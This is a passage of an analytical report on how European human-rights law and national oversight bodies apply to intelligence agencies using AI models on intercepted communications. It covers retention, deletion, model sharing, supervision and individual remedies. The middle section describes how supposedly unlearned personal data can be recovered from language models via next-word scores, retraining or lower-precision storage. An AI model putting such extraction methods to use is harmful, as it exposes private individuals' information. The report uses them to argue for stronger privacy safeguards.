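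| 9 | Make the "support" use of bulk datasets lawful | Accepted; a new law will address it |
| 10 | Find and complete overdue retention reviews | Accepted; reviews completed |
| 11 | Prevent late reviews | Accepted; central register introduced |
| 12 | Base the rules on intrusiveness, not on how a service got the data | Left to the new law |
| 13 | Shorten retention during technical preparation | Accepted, but services may briefly keep data that might become relevant |

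The rejected recommendation may be the most important one for AI. The ministers argued that the current rules require a separate assessment of each dataset, and that assessing datasets together could put almost harmless ones under the strictest controls. That would be a real problem if staff had to assess every dataset in combination with every other, but the CTIVD had asked only for a way to decide when a joint assessment was needed. An obvious case would be training one model on a list of phone subscribers, a set of location records and a leaked customer database, since the model could connect facts that are fairly harmless separately.

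Recommendation 9 comes closest to addressing model training. Some departments used bulk datasets to "support" the services' work without giving the data to investigators, and exempted this use from the rules on access levels, data reduction and retention. The CTIVD's examples of support include improving "models or applications", but it did not specify whether these were AI models. It thought keeping this work separate from investigations gave people reasonable protection in practice, but found the exemption unlawful because no statute allowed it.

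The ministers replied that the datasets were mostly technical and contained very little personal data, but they conceded that the policy had no legal basis. They offered to discuss with the CTIVD how to handle the period until the new law.

### Is training a separate use?

The Dutch reasoning applies well to intercepted messages. An agency that collects emails to find arms smugglers and then trains a model on those emails is using them a second time. The Strasbourg Court treats the use and storage of intercepted material as stages of bulk interception, so training should need its own justification, although the Court has not ruled on this.

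A government could argue that training models is part of interception. The old British law let staff copy material if this was "likely to become necessary" for a permitted purpose, or if it helped the minister carry out interception functions. A generous reading would cover almost any training, but it would also let an agency keep using intercepted messages just because better software might be useful later, without having to consider whether synthetic or public data would suffice.

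### What a model remembers

Training a language model adjusts its numerical settings so that it better predicts the next word, or part of a word, in its training text. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how freight agents write, but it may also learn a passage well enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation is more likely when a passage is repeated, and intercepted emails contain a lot of repetition because each reply in a long exchange may quote all the earlier ones.

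Deleting the emails after training does not change the model's settings. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the unwanted emails, starting from a version that was never trained on them. Because this is expensive for a large model, researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which use some further training and are meant to remove the effects of selected material. A common method reverses the ordinary training step, making the model less likely to produce the original words.

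According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in large language models, unlearning methods tend to hide knowledge more than they erase it. The material can reappear in response to a cleverly worded question, or after a little further training on harmless related text. In the most telling experiments, models recovered forgotten facts after being retrained on independent ones. The retraining could not have taught the models the forgotten facts, so the models must still have held them. *SoK* also notes that one kind of attack is powerful enough to produce knowledge a model never had, so a successful attack does not always prove that unlearning failed.

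*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why deleted knowledge can return when a model is retrained, and a partial remedy. A model represents text internally as patterns of numbers, in which some components are dominant and others minor. Existing deletion methods change the dominant components in ways that retraining easily reverses. A new method that targets the minor components allowed significantly less knowledge to return. The researchers tested it on knowledge about cybersecurity and biology and on a dataset called Years, so it may work less well on thousands of private emails.

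*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most worrying result for personal information. It recovered supposedly forgotten information from the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word, without further training or access to the model's internal workings.

A model's scores for possible next words can reveal a secret even when its answers do not. Suppose a model has "forgotten" that the Lagos shipping agent's wife needs a heart operation, and it responds to a question about her health with "I don't know". If its scores still give "heart" a 2% chance of being the next word, and "knee", "hip" and "eye" only 0.01% each, anyone who sees the scores can guess that the problem is her heart.

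Routine changes to a model can also undo unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* cites an earlier experiment in which storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, could restore the erased information.

These weaknesses matter more for an intelligence agency than for a company whose customers see only finished answers, because the agency's engineers can inspect the scores, retrain the model and compress it. If unlearning only stops the model from answering ordinary questions, it gives the Lagos agent little protection against the agency that intercepted his emails.

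### What would a duty to erase require?

No Strasbourg judgment explains how the rules on destruction apply to an AI model or its outputs. The suggestions below are meant to serve the purpose of those rules, which is that the agency should no longer have the information once its reason for keeping it ends.

Scheduled retraining removes deleted data from a model more reliably than unlearning does. Suppose an agency deletes an intercepted email on 1 July, after keeping it for six months. If the agency retrains its model on the first of every month, using only the emails it still holds, the July version will not contain the deleted email. If it retrains only once a year, on 1 June, the model may retain the email for another eleven months. Each new version must start from a base model that has never been trained on intercepted messages, because an email's influence could otherwise pass from one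 version to the next. To save money, the agency could leave the base model unchanged, train only a small add-on on the intercepted emails, and replace that add-on each time.

Old versions of the model must be deleted too, but an inspector who wants to know why a model flagged the Lagos agent in May may need the May version to repeat the test. One solution would be to keep a sealed copy that only the overseer could run, and to destroy it on a fixed date. The Dutch findings show why the date matters, since technical staff held data for too long after investigators had lost access to it.

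An embedding index, the store of number lists used to search messages by meaning, is easier to clean. Each list comes from one message or part of one, so the system can delete the two together if it has recorded the link. The list should count as an extract of the message, because it is meant to preserve enough of the meaning for an analyst to find the message. An agency will not have to delete anything because of storage costs. If each of 10 million daily emails produced a list of 1,000 numbers, at four bytes per number, the index would grow by 40 gigabytes a day, and a year's worth would fit on a single large hard drive.

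Retention limits are harder to apply to a generated profile because it combines many messages with different deletion dates. If a profile describes someone as "short of money" based on an email that has since been deleted, nobody can check whether the description was ever true. The agency could link each statement to its sources and delete the statement when the last source expires, unless an analyst had recorded a reason to keep it. Without such links, the agency would have to delete the whole profile or rewrite it from the material it still held.

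The British exception that let agencies keep intelligence reports after deleting the messages they cited could become a loophole for AI-enabled monitoring. The exception is reasonable for reports on messages that an analyst has viewed, because governments need a record of the intelligence they acted on. But an agency should not be able to keep automatically generated profiles of thousands of people indefinitely by calling them reports.

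All of this depends on knowing which messages contributed to which model, index or profile. The CTIVD recommended studying automated tracing mainly so that the services could show what their bulk datasets had contributed to intelligence. The same records would make deletion possible, and without them a service cannot credibly promise it, so the ministers' reservations about storage and complexity deserve some scepticism.

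### Does sharing a model amount to sharing the data?

If GCHQ trained a model on intercepted emails and gave a copy to a foreign partner, it could argue that it had sent only numbers and software. For many models this would be largely true. A classifier that returns a single score cannot reproduce the text of an email, and it may contain no detectable trace of most of the people whose messages helped to train it.

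The argument is much weaker for a language model that has memorised passages. A partner who holds a complete copy of the model can inspect its scores, retrain it and search it for names without GCHQ knowing. The sensible default would be to treat such a model as intercepted material, subject to the conditions in paragraph 362, unless the agency has good evidence that nobody can extract personal information from it.

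Tests could provide some of that evidence. Before training, the agency could add 1,000 invented sentences to the emails, each giving a fictitious person a random six-digit account number. Afterwards, it could check whether the model scored the correct numbers higher than other random ones. If it did, the model had memorised some of the invented details and had probably memorised real ones too. Finding no memorisation would be less conclusive, because the partner might have better methods for extracting details or invent new ones.

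A model can also harm people without revealing the text of their emails. If the embargo classifier has learned to flag a known smuggler's sign-off, a partner could use it to find him and innocent people who write to him. Before sharing the classifier, GCHQ should therefore consider how the partner could use it against people, as well as what it could reveal of their emails.

Letting the partner query a model that stays in Britain would be safer than giving the partner a copy. GCHQ could hide the raw scores, record every query, replace the model when its training data expire and withdraw access if the partner misused it. Once a copy was abroad, GCHQ could do none of this and would have to rely on the partner's promises.

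Those promises would also need updating, because a partner could return or destroy all the emails, as the British code required, and still keep a model trained on them. Sharing agreements should therefore prohibit partners from training models on the emails without the consent of the state that shared them, and require partners to destroy any resulting models, indexes and profiles along with the emails.

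## Supervision while the system runs

After an authorising body approves a plan, someone has to check how the agency carries it out. In paragraph 356 of *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights required an independent authority to supervise every stage of bulk interception: the authorisation and its renewals, the choice of bearers, the choice and use of selectors and queries, and the use, storage, sharing and deletion of the material. The supervisor must be able to assess whether each action is necessary and proportionate, given how far it intrudes on the people affected. Agencies must keep detailed records at each stage to make this assessment possible.

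The Court did not say how often supervisors must visit, whether they must see the systems as well as the paperwork, or what a detailed record contains. It is fairly obvious that the record for a selector should include the address, the date, the analyst's name and her reason, but deciding what to record for an AI model is a large part of the difficulty of supervising it.

### How British inspectors checked warrants

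In 2016, inspectors working for the commissioner who then supervised British interception carried out their inspections in three steps. They first chose a sample of warrants covering different crimes and threats, paying special attention to those that intruded heavily on bystanders, had run for a long time or had captured confidential communications such as a lawyer's. They then spent several days reading the files, including analysts' written reasons for adding selectors. Finally, they interviewed operational, legal and technical staff about anything unclear and, where necessary, looked at the systems.

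That year they inspected 970 warrants, equal to 61% of the number in force at the end of the year. This proportion is high, but it covers interception warrants of every kind, most of them targeted. It also measures how many warrant files were inspected rather than how many searches. GCHQ's bulk systems held many thousands of selectors under a small number of warrants, so inspectors could have read every bulk warrant and still have checked only a few of the selectors.

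IPCO took over this work in 2017. Its Judicial Commissioners approve warrants and oversee inspections, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires agencies to give them the documents and help they ask for, which can include access to equipment and systems. British inspectors therefore have the legal power to examine an AI model while it is running, although they would need to know what to ask for to use that power well.

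### What a warrant file leaves out

Suppose inspectors visit an agency that has been running the embargo classifier for three months. The warrant file lists the purpose, the cable routes and the expected 2,000 flagged emails a day, but the inspectors cannot tell from it whether the model still behaves as it did when the commissioner approved it. No Strasbourg judgment lists the records an agency must keep about a model, so the records in the table are suggestions.

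| Record | What an inspector could find out from it |
|---|---|
| Every model version, with dates and approvals | Which version flagged the Lagos agent's email in May, and whether anyone had replaced the approved one |
| All test results, including failures | Whether the agency kept changing the test until the model passed |
| Every change of threshold | Whether someone lowered the cut-off during a crisis and forgot to raise it again |
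| Queries and instructions | Whether an analyst asked a language model about a journalist, or about her neighbour |
| Outputs and what followed | How many flags led to a reading, a new selector or a watchlist entry |
| Error rates by group | Whether innocent people who write in one language attract more flags than others |

Some of these checks require only counting. If the system reads 8 million English emails and 2 million French ones a day and flags 1,000 of each, a French email is four times as likely to be flagged. Nearly all the flags in this example are wrong, so most of the difference comes from errors, and the inspector can find it without reading anybody's email. Other groups are harder to check. The agency may not know a sender's religion or ethnic origin, and it should not start recording them just to help an inspector calculate an error rate. It would be better to test the system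 with invented emails that differ only in the sender's name.

Finding out what the model misses is more difficult. Suppose it overlooks 100 relevant emails a day among 10 million. An inspector who read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged emails would intrude on thousands of people and, nine times out of ten, find none of the relevant ones. A better test is to plant 200 invented smuggling emails in the traffic. If the model caught 80% in its original tests and now catches 120 of the 200, or 60%, it has clearly deteriorated.

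The test has to use the running system, because testing a copy of the model in a laboratory would not show that an earlier filter had discarded half the emails. Someone on the supervisor's staff must also be able to write convincing test emails, insert them safely and make sure no analyst mistakes them for real intelligence.

Detailed records can conflict with the duty to delete. A log of every score would grow by 3.65 billion entries a year, each linked to the sender of an email that the agency may already have deleted. A workable compromise would be to keep totals for all emails, and full records both for flagged emails and for a small random sample of the rest, with a deletion date for each.

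### The questions in Britain's Assessment Aid

The closest thing Britain has to an official checklist is the AI Proportionality Assessment Aid of April 2025. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel divided it into four stages of a model's life: concept, development, operation and exploitation of results.

At the concept stage, before the agency has built anything, the aid's questions cover whether the model would be a new capability, a step change in scale or a minor improvement, what harm false positives and false negatives would do, and who would check that retraining happens when it should. Another question is whether more intrusion during training could mean less in operation. For the embargo classifier, staff might have to read several thousand real emails to label them, and the agency would have to explain why this would mean less intrusion for other people once the classifier is running.

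The development questions cover where the training and testing data came from, whether the agency could use less of it, and what someone could infer from it. The panel also asks whether the labels reveal sensitive facts that the purpose does not require. For example, if a staff member labels a training email "smuggler, wife ill", the note about the wife's illness does not help the classifier. If the agency further trains a model supplied by an outside company, the panel asks whether data could leak back to that company.

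Once the model is in operation, the aid covers whether the live data match the data used in testing, whether staff can understand the results, and whether they can stop the process partway to avoid producing unnecessary results. It also covers whether the volume is too high for human inspection. Checking this is more useful than checking whether a human is involved, because 2,000 flags a day could easily overwhelm a small team.

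Exploitation covers what people and other software do with the results. The panel asks who can see the results, what training those people have had, and how staff report harm caused by a result. It also asks about "model chains", where one model's results go into another model, or back into the same one as training data, without human intervention. If the embargo classifier learned from its own unchecked flags, it would treat its early mistakes as confirmed cases of smuggling.

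The aid is not binding. IPCO (2025) noted when announcing it that the panel is not a decision-making body and that its advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner's decision. An IPCO newsletter (2025) describes the aid as support for people deciding whether a particular model is a suitable and justified means of achieving an operational aim. An agency could therefore ignore the aid without breaking the law. But the legal test of proportionality involves considering whether a less intrusive method would do, and a commissioner who got a poor answer to the aid's questions would have grounds to doubt that the agency had met that test.

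The questions build on the 2023 framework by Janjeva and colleagues, including Muffy Calder, who chairs the panel. The framework groups its questions under six factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. It drew on interviews and focus groups with only 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement, so it reflects the concerns of people who use surveillance powers better than those of people subject to them.

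Several interviewees distrusted any numerical scoring of intrusion, and some feared that it would create "false confidence". They were probably right about intrusion, since nobody can say how many freight emails an agency would have to read to intrude as much as it does by reading one medical letter. The objection does not apply to error rates, which an agency can measure and a supervisor can check.

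### Following the message and following the model

The Strasbourg Court's stages cover the handling of a message from the cable to the intelligence report. The aid covers the development and use of a model, from the first idea to the use of its results. They overlap when the model processes the message, but each also covers things the other doesn't.

The Court's four stages begin with capture, so they do not directly cover the decision to build a model, the choice of supplier or the testing. A supervisor who looked only at those stages would see what the classifier flagged but might never ask how it was trained. Training on intercepted emails falls under the Court's rules on use and storage, but training on purchased or public data may not, even though it affects the flags just as much.

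The aid does not cover which cables an agency should tap or who must approve the operation, because Janjeva and colleagues deliberately limited their framework to the analysis of data that an agency already has. A model could therefore do well on every question in the aid while processing traffic that the agency had no good reason to capture. The aid also does not require an independent person to check the answers, and independent checking is the main point of paragraph 356.

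Inspectors who sample warrants can also miss faults in models that several operations share. The panel notes that one concept can lead to several models, each model can serve several operations, and one operation can use several models. Inspectors might see the same translation model in 40 warrant files and never examine it, because each file mentions it only as background equipment. If the model regularly mistranslated a Yoruba word for "parcel" as "weapon", the mistake would affect all 40 operations.

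A register of models, linked to the warrants under which each one runs, would solve much of this. Janjeva and colleagues propose a similar function that would count the automated systems an organisation uses, track the growth in data processing and map how the systems feed into one another. They also point out that British law requires the selection of intercepted material for examination to be necessary and proportionate "in all the circumstances". In their view, the agency must therefore reassess necessity and proportionality whenever it selects old material, whether a person or a machine does the selecting.

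### The Dutch dispute over automated analysis

In the Netherlands, the intelligence services and their supervisor, the CTIVD, have been unable to agree on which software the strictest rules cover. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems, can question staff under oath and can bring in outside experts. Since September 2023 it has continuously monitored how the services manage their data, and it meets their chief information officers every quarter.

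Under the Temporary Act, the CTIVD can stop an operation or have the data destroyed if it finds that a service has used certain powers unlawfully. At first, though, it lacked the staff and office space to supervise the whole Act. *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, the Dutch interior ministry, includes the CTIVD's own account of the shortage. The government had promised the CTIVD ten extra staff in 2022, but the CTIVD could not resume recruiting until it got a second, temporary office in 2025. The TIB, which reviews requests in advance, would not assess requests for operations that the CTIVD could not supervise, so the services could use several new powers only in a few trial cases or not at all.

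By 1 October 2025 the CTIVD was ready to supervise every part of the Act except automated analysis of communications data from bulk interception. A legal disagreement was holding up supervision of that analysis, while shortages had delayed supervision of the other parts.

The ordinary intelligence act of 2017 covers automated analysis in Article 60, which grants a general power, and Article 50, which sets specific rules for analysing communications data from bulk interception. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a written exchange with the Dutch senate, ministers explained that the services and their overseers disagree about when Article 50 applies. The services believe that it applies only when they analyse the data to identify people or organisations for a current investigation. They regard all other analysis as technical support, for which Article 60 is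 enough. The TIB and the CTIVD believe that Article 50 covers automated analysis in every phase before the data can enter an investigation or an intelligence report.

Suppose software groups millions of accounts by who contacts whom, and a service uses the groups to decide which traffic to keep. A month later, an analyst uses the same groups to identify the Lagos agent's associates. Only the analyst's search would clearly fall under Article 50 as the services read it, but the grouping would too as the overseers read it.

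The overseers' reading fits paragraph 356 better, because the Court wanted supervision at every stage and the early phases affect the most people. The services have a point, though, because software that only detects whether a packet contains video or text also analyses data automatically, and requiring special permission for that would be excessive. A better dividing line might be whether the software's output describes or ranks people, or determines whose data the service keeps. The CTIVD raised much the same problem when it criticised bulk datasets used for "support".

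The services responded to the dispute by not using the power. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), dated 21 April, ministers told the lower house that this was worrying because it made the services less effective at detecting threats. They gave no example of a missed threat. Talks were continuing, and if they failed, the ministers thought the Council of State should decide.

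That route is difficult because a minister can appeal only against a binding ruling that something is unlawful, and the overseers have nothing to rule on while the services neither request nor use the power. The services could end the deadlock by submitting a request and challenging a refusal. Janjeva and colleagues cite the scholar Murray's observation that agencies have to apply legal concepts in their daily work, but people learn what the law means largely from cases and regulators' decisions after the event. In this case, the services avoided an analysis that might have been unlawful by waiting, but they also delayed the decision that would have clarified the law.

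Ministers want the next intelligence act to settle the dispute. In June 2026 they wrote that the act would follow the Strasbourg case law, with safeguards that increase as the services assess, store and exploit data (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg*, 2026). This principle alone will not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how much control the early, technical phases need.

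By December 2025 the CTIVD had issued no binding rulings of unlawfulness under the Temporary Act. It said that milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could go further. A dispute in an area where its findings are not binding makes that plausible. The CTIVD concluded that certain cyber security partnerships between the services and private companies were unlawful because no statute provided for them. It told the heads of the services in December 2023 and ministers in April 2024. They disagreed, and in February 2025 it took its concerns to parliament. The services have since been drafting policy rules for the partnerships.

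In September 2025 the CTIVD also announced an exploratory inquiry into the services' use of AI and automated analysis. The inquiry aims to describe the applications and their risks to citizens in general terms, and the CTIVD can then decide whether to investigate their lawfulness. Although the CTIVD had direct access to the services' systems, it still had to find out in broad terms what AI they were using.

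### Direct access and automated checks

An early result of closer Dutch supervision is the CTIVD's report no. 85, which it sent to ministers in July 2026. The report examines filters, the software that determines which intercepted traffic the services keep. The AIVD's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026), a briefing note by the civilian service, summarises the findings. The CTIVD found some carelessness but nothing unlawful. It recommended that the services define their terms consistently, clarify what a second person must check when reviewing a filter, and take account of changes in the data flows. The services accepted all the recommendations. The note's description of the report as largely positive comes from a service under inspection, but that service had no reason to exaggerate the criticisms.

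Under a political promise made after a referendum on the 2017 act, the Dutch services have had to discard traffic from sites such as Netflix and Spotify before it reaches their systems. Ministers want to filter it out later instead, because foreign hackers can hide in such traffic. Neither the TIB nor the CTIVD objected. The services' systems would initially take in more irrelevant traffic, and people's privacy would depend more on the later filter working properly.

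The recommendation about changing data flows also applies to AI. A filter can start to fail without anyone changing it, because people have switched to a new messaging app. Software could check for this every night by running a fixed set of test emails through the filter and alerting the supervisor if the results changed. It could also calculate a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the running model's file and compare it with the approved version's code, since changing any setting would change the code. Other automated checks could compare the number of flags each day with the approved limit, or look for searches by staff whose permission had expired.

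Checks like these run every day instead of once or twice a year, and nobody has to read private messages to carry them out. But they can't show whether a reason is good, so an analyst who looks up her neighbour and types "possible link to arms buyer" would pass.

Staff shortages are an argument for automated checks, but they also make such checks harder to introduce, because building and maintaining them takes staff. In the Eerste Kamer exchange, ministers said the specialists needed to run two separate filtering systems were expensive and hard to find. If the intelligence services have trouble hiring them, a small supervisory body competing for the same people will probably have more trouble.

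Secrecy limits the help a supervisor can get from counterparts in other countries. The CTIVD complained that supervisors cannot investigate what happens to shared data in another country or discuss it with their counterparts there, and called this a gap in oversight. Ministers replied in the Tweede Kamer exchange that they saw no gap. They said supervisors may compare methods and public reports, but a foreign supervisor has no right to see Dutch state secrets. Their position is understandable for operational details but less convincing for a fault in a shared model. If Dutch inspectors discovered that a model also used in Germany flagged anyone who mentioned a particular mosque, they might be unable to warn their German colleagues.

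Direct access also leaves a supervisor dependent on the agency's tools. As the CTIVD found with bulk datasets, an access log may not show whether a user was entitled to the data, and an inspector with full access to such a log still can't tell. If the agency builds her a dashboard, she will see only what its engineers decided to record.

A supervisor can reduce this dependence by drawing her own samples from the raw records and keeping her test emails secret from the model's developers. She could also install her own permanent software in the agency's systems, but a fault in it might interrupt an operation or let a hacker in. She would also be responsible for part of the system she was inspecting.

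A supervisor with few engineers could start with three checks: the nightly fingerprint, the daily count of flags and a monthly round of planted emails. These would cover every model that decides what an agency keeps or whom its analysts read about. The agency would pay for the engineering, while the supervisor would choose the planted emails and receive the results directly. The supervisor's inspectors could then spend their visits on what software cannot check, such as whether the analyst who opened the Lagos agent's other emails had a good reason.

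## Review after the event and remedies for individuals

The Lagos shipping agent will probably never learn whether GCHQ intercepted his email, so he has no confirmed interception to complain about. The European Court of Human Rights therefore required a remedy for anyone who suspects interception (*Big Brother Watch*, paragraphs 357 to 359). The agent must be able to challenge either the suspected interception or the whole system's compliance with the Convention.

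A state can notify people once secrecy is no longer necessary, or it can let anyone complain without having been notified. The Court thought an open complaints procedure might even protect people better. A duty to notify usually has an exception for national security, and an agency may not know where a foreign target lives. Sweden had such a duty towards people whom its signals intelligence agency had searched for individually, but because of secrecy, the agency had never notified anyone.

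If a state does not notify people, the complaints body has to meet stricter conditions. It need not be a court, but it must be independent of the executive, conduct fair proceedings and, as far as possible, hear both sides. It must give reasons for its decisions, and they must bind the agency, in particular orders to stop unlawful interception or destroy unlawfully held material. The European Court of Human Rights restated these conditions in *Association confraternelle de la presse judiciaire c. France* (2024), a decision on France's intelligence law.

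A tribunal can give reasons without telling the complainant whether anyone read his email. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the Court let a tribunal reply only that it had made no ruling in the complainant's favour, which could mean either that nobody had intercepted his messages or that the interception was lawful. Reasons mainly benefit the public, because they show how the tribunal interprets the rules and weighs privacy against security.

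### The British tribunal and the Swedish inspectorate

In Britain, complaints go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whose members hold or have held high judicial office. They can see secret documents and hold public hearings where possible. In closed hearings, they can ask a lawyer, the Counsel to the Tribunal, to argue for complainants who cannot have their own lawyer present. They can quash a warrant, order the destruction of material and award compensation, and they publish their rulings.

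The tribunal has sometimes ruled against GCHQ over bulk interception. In June 2015 it found that the agency had kept one organisation's emails for too long, and had broken its own procedure when it selected emails of the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa for examination. Both errors occurred after a minister had signed the warrant, so checking the warrant could not have revealed them. Although the tribunal had full access to the agency's records, it first named an Egyptian human rights group as the organisation whose emails GCHQ had kept too long, and later corrected this to Amnesty International.

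The Strasbourg Court may yet rule on Britain's current system. According to *Rethinking Procedural Safeguards in the Digital Age*, the campaign group Liberty lodged a case in May 2024 about bulk warrants under the 2016 Act, and it is still pending.

In Sweden, a complainant could ask the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate to check whether the agency had intercepted his messages unlawfully. The inspectorate also supervised the agency, so a complaint could require it to review its own earlier supervision. It gave complainants no reasons for its conclusions. The European Court of Human Rights held that other safeguards did not sufficiently compensate for these two defects.

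The Swedish government responded to the judgment with an inquiry, which reported in 2023. To fix the defects, Sweden would have to move complaints to a body that does not supervise the agency, or add an appeal to such a body, and let that body publish its reasons. The Court's later decision on France suggests that adding an appeal would be enough.

### Complainants abroad

For several years the British tribunal would not have examined the Lagos agent's human rights complaint, because it held in 2016 that the United Kingdom owed no duties under the Convention to people outside the country whose communications it intercepted. The people the tribunal turned away included Joshua Wieder, an IT worker in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher in Berlin.

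In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the Strasbourg Court ruled unanimously for the applicants. It reasoned that the interference with their privacy happened in the United Kingdom, where the agency intercepted, searched, examined and used their messages. It compared this with a state searching someone's home while he is abroad. The state could hardly claim that his absence put the search outside its jurisdiction.

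This matters for bulk interception because agencies direct most of it at people abroad. This would help the Lagos agent less if a partner outside Europe intercepted his email, ran a model on it and sent GCHQ only a flag. He could probably complain about GCHQ's use of the flag, since that would happen in Britain, but no European court could examine how the partner had produced it.

### Switzerland applies the whole test

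Swiss judges have applied the Strasbourg test to a whole national system. The case began in August 2017, when the association Digitale Gesellschaft and seven individuals, including journalists and a lawyer, asked the Federal Intelligence Service to stop intercepting radio and cable traffic. The service replied that interception affected them no more than anyone else. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court agreed and added that they could use data protection law to ask what the service held about them.

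The Federal Supreme Court overturned that ruling in December 2020. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil A-6444/2020* (2025) summarises its reasons, which show why a right to see one's data is a poor remedy for bulk interception. The service could postpone its answer until the retention period ended, and the answer might not show where the data came from. The service's databases also held only a fraction of what it had processed, and nobody had sorted the captured data by person at the start of the process.

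The service told the court in 2018 that none of the complainants appeared in the relevant database in connection with an interception mission, but that didn't show whether it had captured and searched their messages. The Supreme Court concluded that people who cannot challenge a particular interception must be able to challenge the system, including internal instructions and what the agency and its supervisors do in practice. The argument is at least as strong for AI-enabled monitoring, because a model can score everyone's emails without creating a file under anyone's name.

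The Federal Administrative Court then examined the system and gave judgment on 19 November 2025. Its press release, *Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights* (2025), reports these results:

| What the court examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Circumstances in which the service may intercept | Passed: sufficiently foreseeable |
| Prior authorisation | Passed: an independent court decides |
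| Quality of the data | Failed: no guarantee that the service processes only relevant and accurate data |
| Journalists' sources and lawyers' communications | Failed: no guarantees to protect them |
| Supervision of information gathering | Failed: not effective enough |
| Later review | Failed: no sufficiently effective remedy |

The Federal Administrative Court's finding on authorisation is slightly awkward, because its own judges approve the cable missions. The complainants had asked the court to question those judges. Still, court authorisation is more than the European Court of Human Rights requires, and the system failed on most of the other points.

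The Swiss court's finding on accuracy is its most significant for AI. The Strasbourg Court's eight criteria do not mention accuracy, but the Swiss court treated it as something the law must guarantee, even in a system that searches with selectors. A service that adds a model whose flags are mostly wrong would presumably need a way to keep those errors from being recorded as facts in its files.

The Federal Administrative Court concluded from its findings that radio and cable interception as a whole should stop, but it gave the legislature five years to repair the law because a revision was already under way and interception was important for intelligence. If the law still falls short by then, interception must end. This is a stronger sanction than any in the two 2021 Strasbourg judgments, but during those five years the service may continue an interference that the court has found unjustified.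 Digitale Gesellschaft wanted an immediate stop, according to heise online's *Court Halts Mass Surveillance of Swiss Intelligence Service*.

The judgment was open to appeal, but the intelligence service accepted it in January 2026. By June the government had decided to include the repairs in a supplementary package of amendments and planned to open a public consultation on the package in October, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025, updated since the judgment).

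Parliament was moving faster on wider powers. The lower house wanted to let the service use AI for profiling, according to Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will dem Nachrichtendienst KI-Profiling erlauben* (2022). On 16 September 2026 the upper house backed more powers in principle, as Diemer (2026) reported in *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst*. WOZ's *Demonstrierende im Visier* (2026) criticised the plan to use AI in surveillance. Parliament should preferably create the remedy first, since people may otherwise be unable to challenge AI-generated profiles for years.

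Digitale Gesellschaft has meanwhile kept asking for its data. The Kommando Cyber, the army command involved in the interception, answered a request from 2 August 2025 almost a year later, in a formal decision, *Verfügung vom 31.07.2026* (2026). The association's lawyer had filed another request in June 2026. Györffy's *Auskunftsgesuch betreffend Datenbearbeitung im Rahmen der Kabelaufklärung* (2026) cites the court's description of the interception as secret mass surveillance.

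### Why the French algorithms escaped a ruling

The European Court of Human Rights has had one chance to rule on a state's use of algorithms to search communications data, and it did not decide the issue. In fourteen applications, journalists, lawyers and their professional bodies challenged France's 2015 intelligence law, including its use of algorithms to look for signs of a threat in network traffic. The government said it used all its surveillance techniques only in a targeted way, and the applicants replied that the algorithms were untargeted. Privacy International's *Association Confraternelle de la Judiciaire v France*, a page about its intervention in the case, calls the algorithms "black boxes".

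Twelve of the applicants applied to the European Court of Human Rights within two months of the law's entry into force, without first complaining in France. The other two, both journalists at *Le Monde*, had complained to the CNCTR, the French oversight commission, and then to the Council of State. They could speak at the Council of State's closed hearing but had to leave before an independent legal adviser gave an opinion on the case. The judges told them only that the court had carried out the check and that no action was needed. The journalists had not relied on the European Convention on Human Rights in those proceedings.

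In a decision of 10 December 2024, published on 16 January 2025, the Court declared all fourteen applications inadmissible. It rejected the privacy and free expression complaints because the applicants had not first made these arguments in the French courts. It also found the complaints about the remedy manifestly ill-founded. The Court has therefore not decided whether the algorithms comply with the right to privacy.

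The Court decided that the French remedy is effective in principle. Like the Swedish inspectorate, the commission supervises surveillance and hears complaints, but a complainant can then go to specialised judges at the Council of State. Those judges see the secret files and can raise legal points the complainant could not have known about. They can cancel an authorisation, order the destruction of data and award compensation. Only five of 35 European states in a comparative survey offered later review by a court.

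A French complainant who loses still learns little more about his own case than a Swedish one did. The French system's stronger points are that its judges are separate from the supervisor, make binding decisions and explain their view of the law when someone raises a legal question. In March 2024, for example, they held that the powers to collect communications data, including the algorithms, were compatible with the Convention. Someone who challenges the powers on that ground in France and loses can now take the challenge to Strasbourg.

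The French figures are less reassuring. Between its creation in 2015 and the end of 2023, the commission received 391 complaints, none of which led it to recommend stopping surveillance or destroying data. By then the Council of State had made about 40 decisions on surveillance techniques and found nothing unlawful. Yet the commission's own inspections kept finding irregularities, which in 2023 included surveillance that continued after permission had expired and raw data that the services had kept too long.

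This contrast suggests that individual complaints are a poor way to discover mistakes. If an AI model wrongly flags thousands of people, few of them will complain, and those who do may not know what went wrong. But the contrast does not prove that the remedy is defective, since most people who complain are probably not under surveillance.

### Can a tribunal repeat what the model did?

The Strasbourg court has not explained in any judgment how to review a decision that began with an AI model, so what follows is analysis. Suppose the embargo classifier flagged the Lagos agent's email in May, and he complains to the tribunal in November because border police have started stopping him.

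The tribunal must first find the complainant in the agency's systems. The French commission asked the two journalists for their telephone numbers and proof that the lines were theirs. This works for a telephone tap, but searching for one email address could miss a flag on the complainant's other account, or a profile that describes him without naming him. A wider search would require the agency to link more accounts to him. The tribunal could ask for his consent first, though he may reasonably hesitate to give the agency a list of all his accounts.

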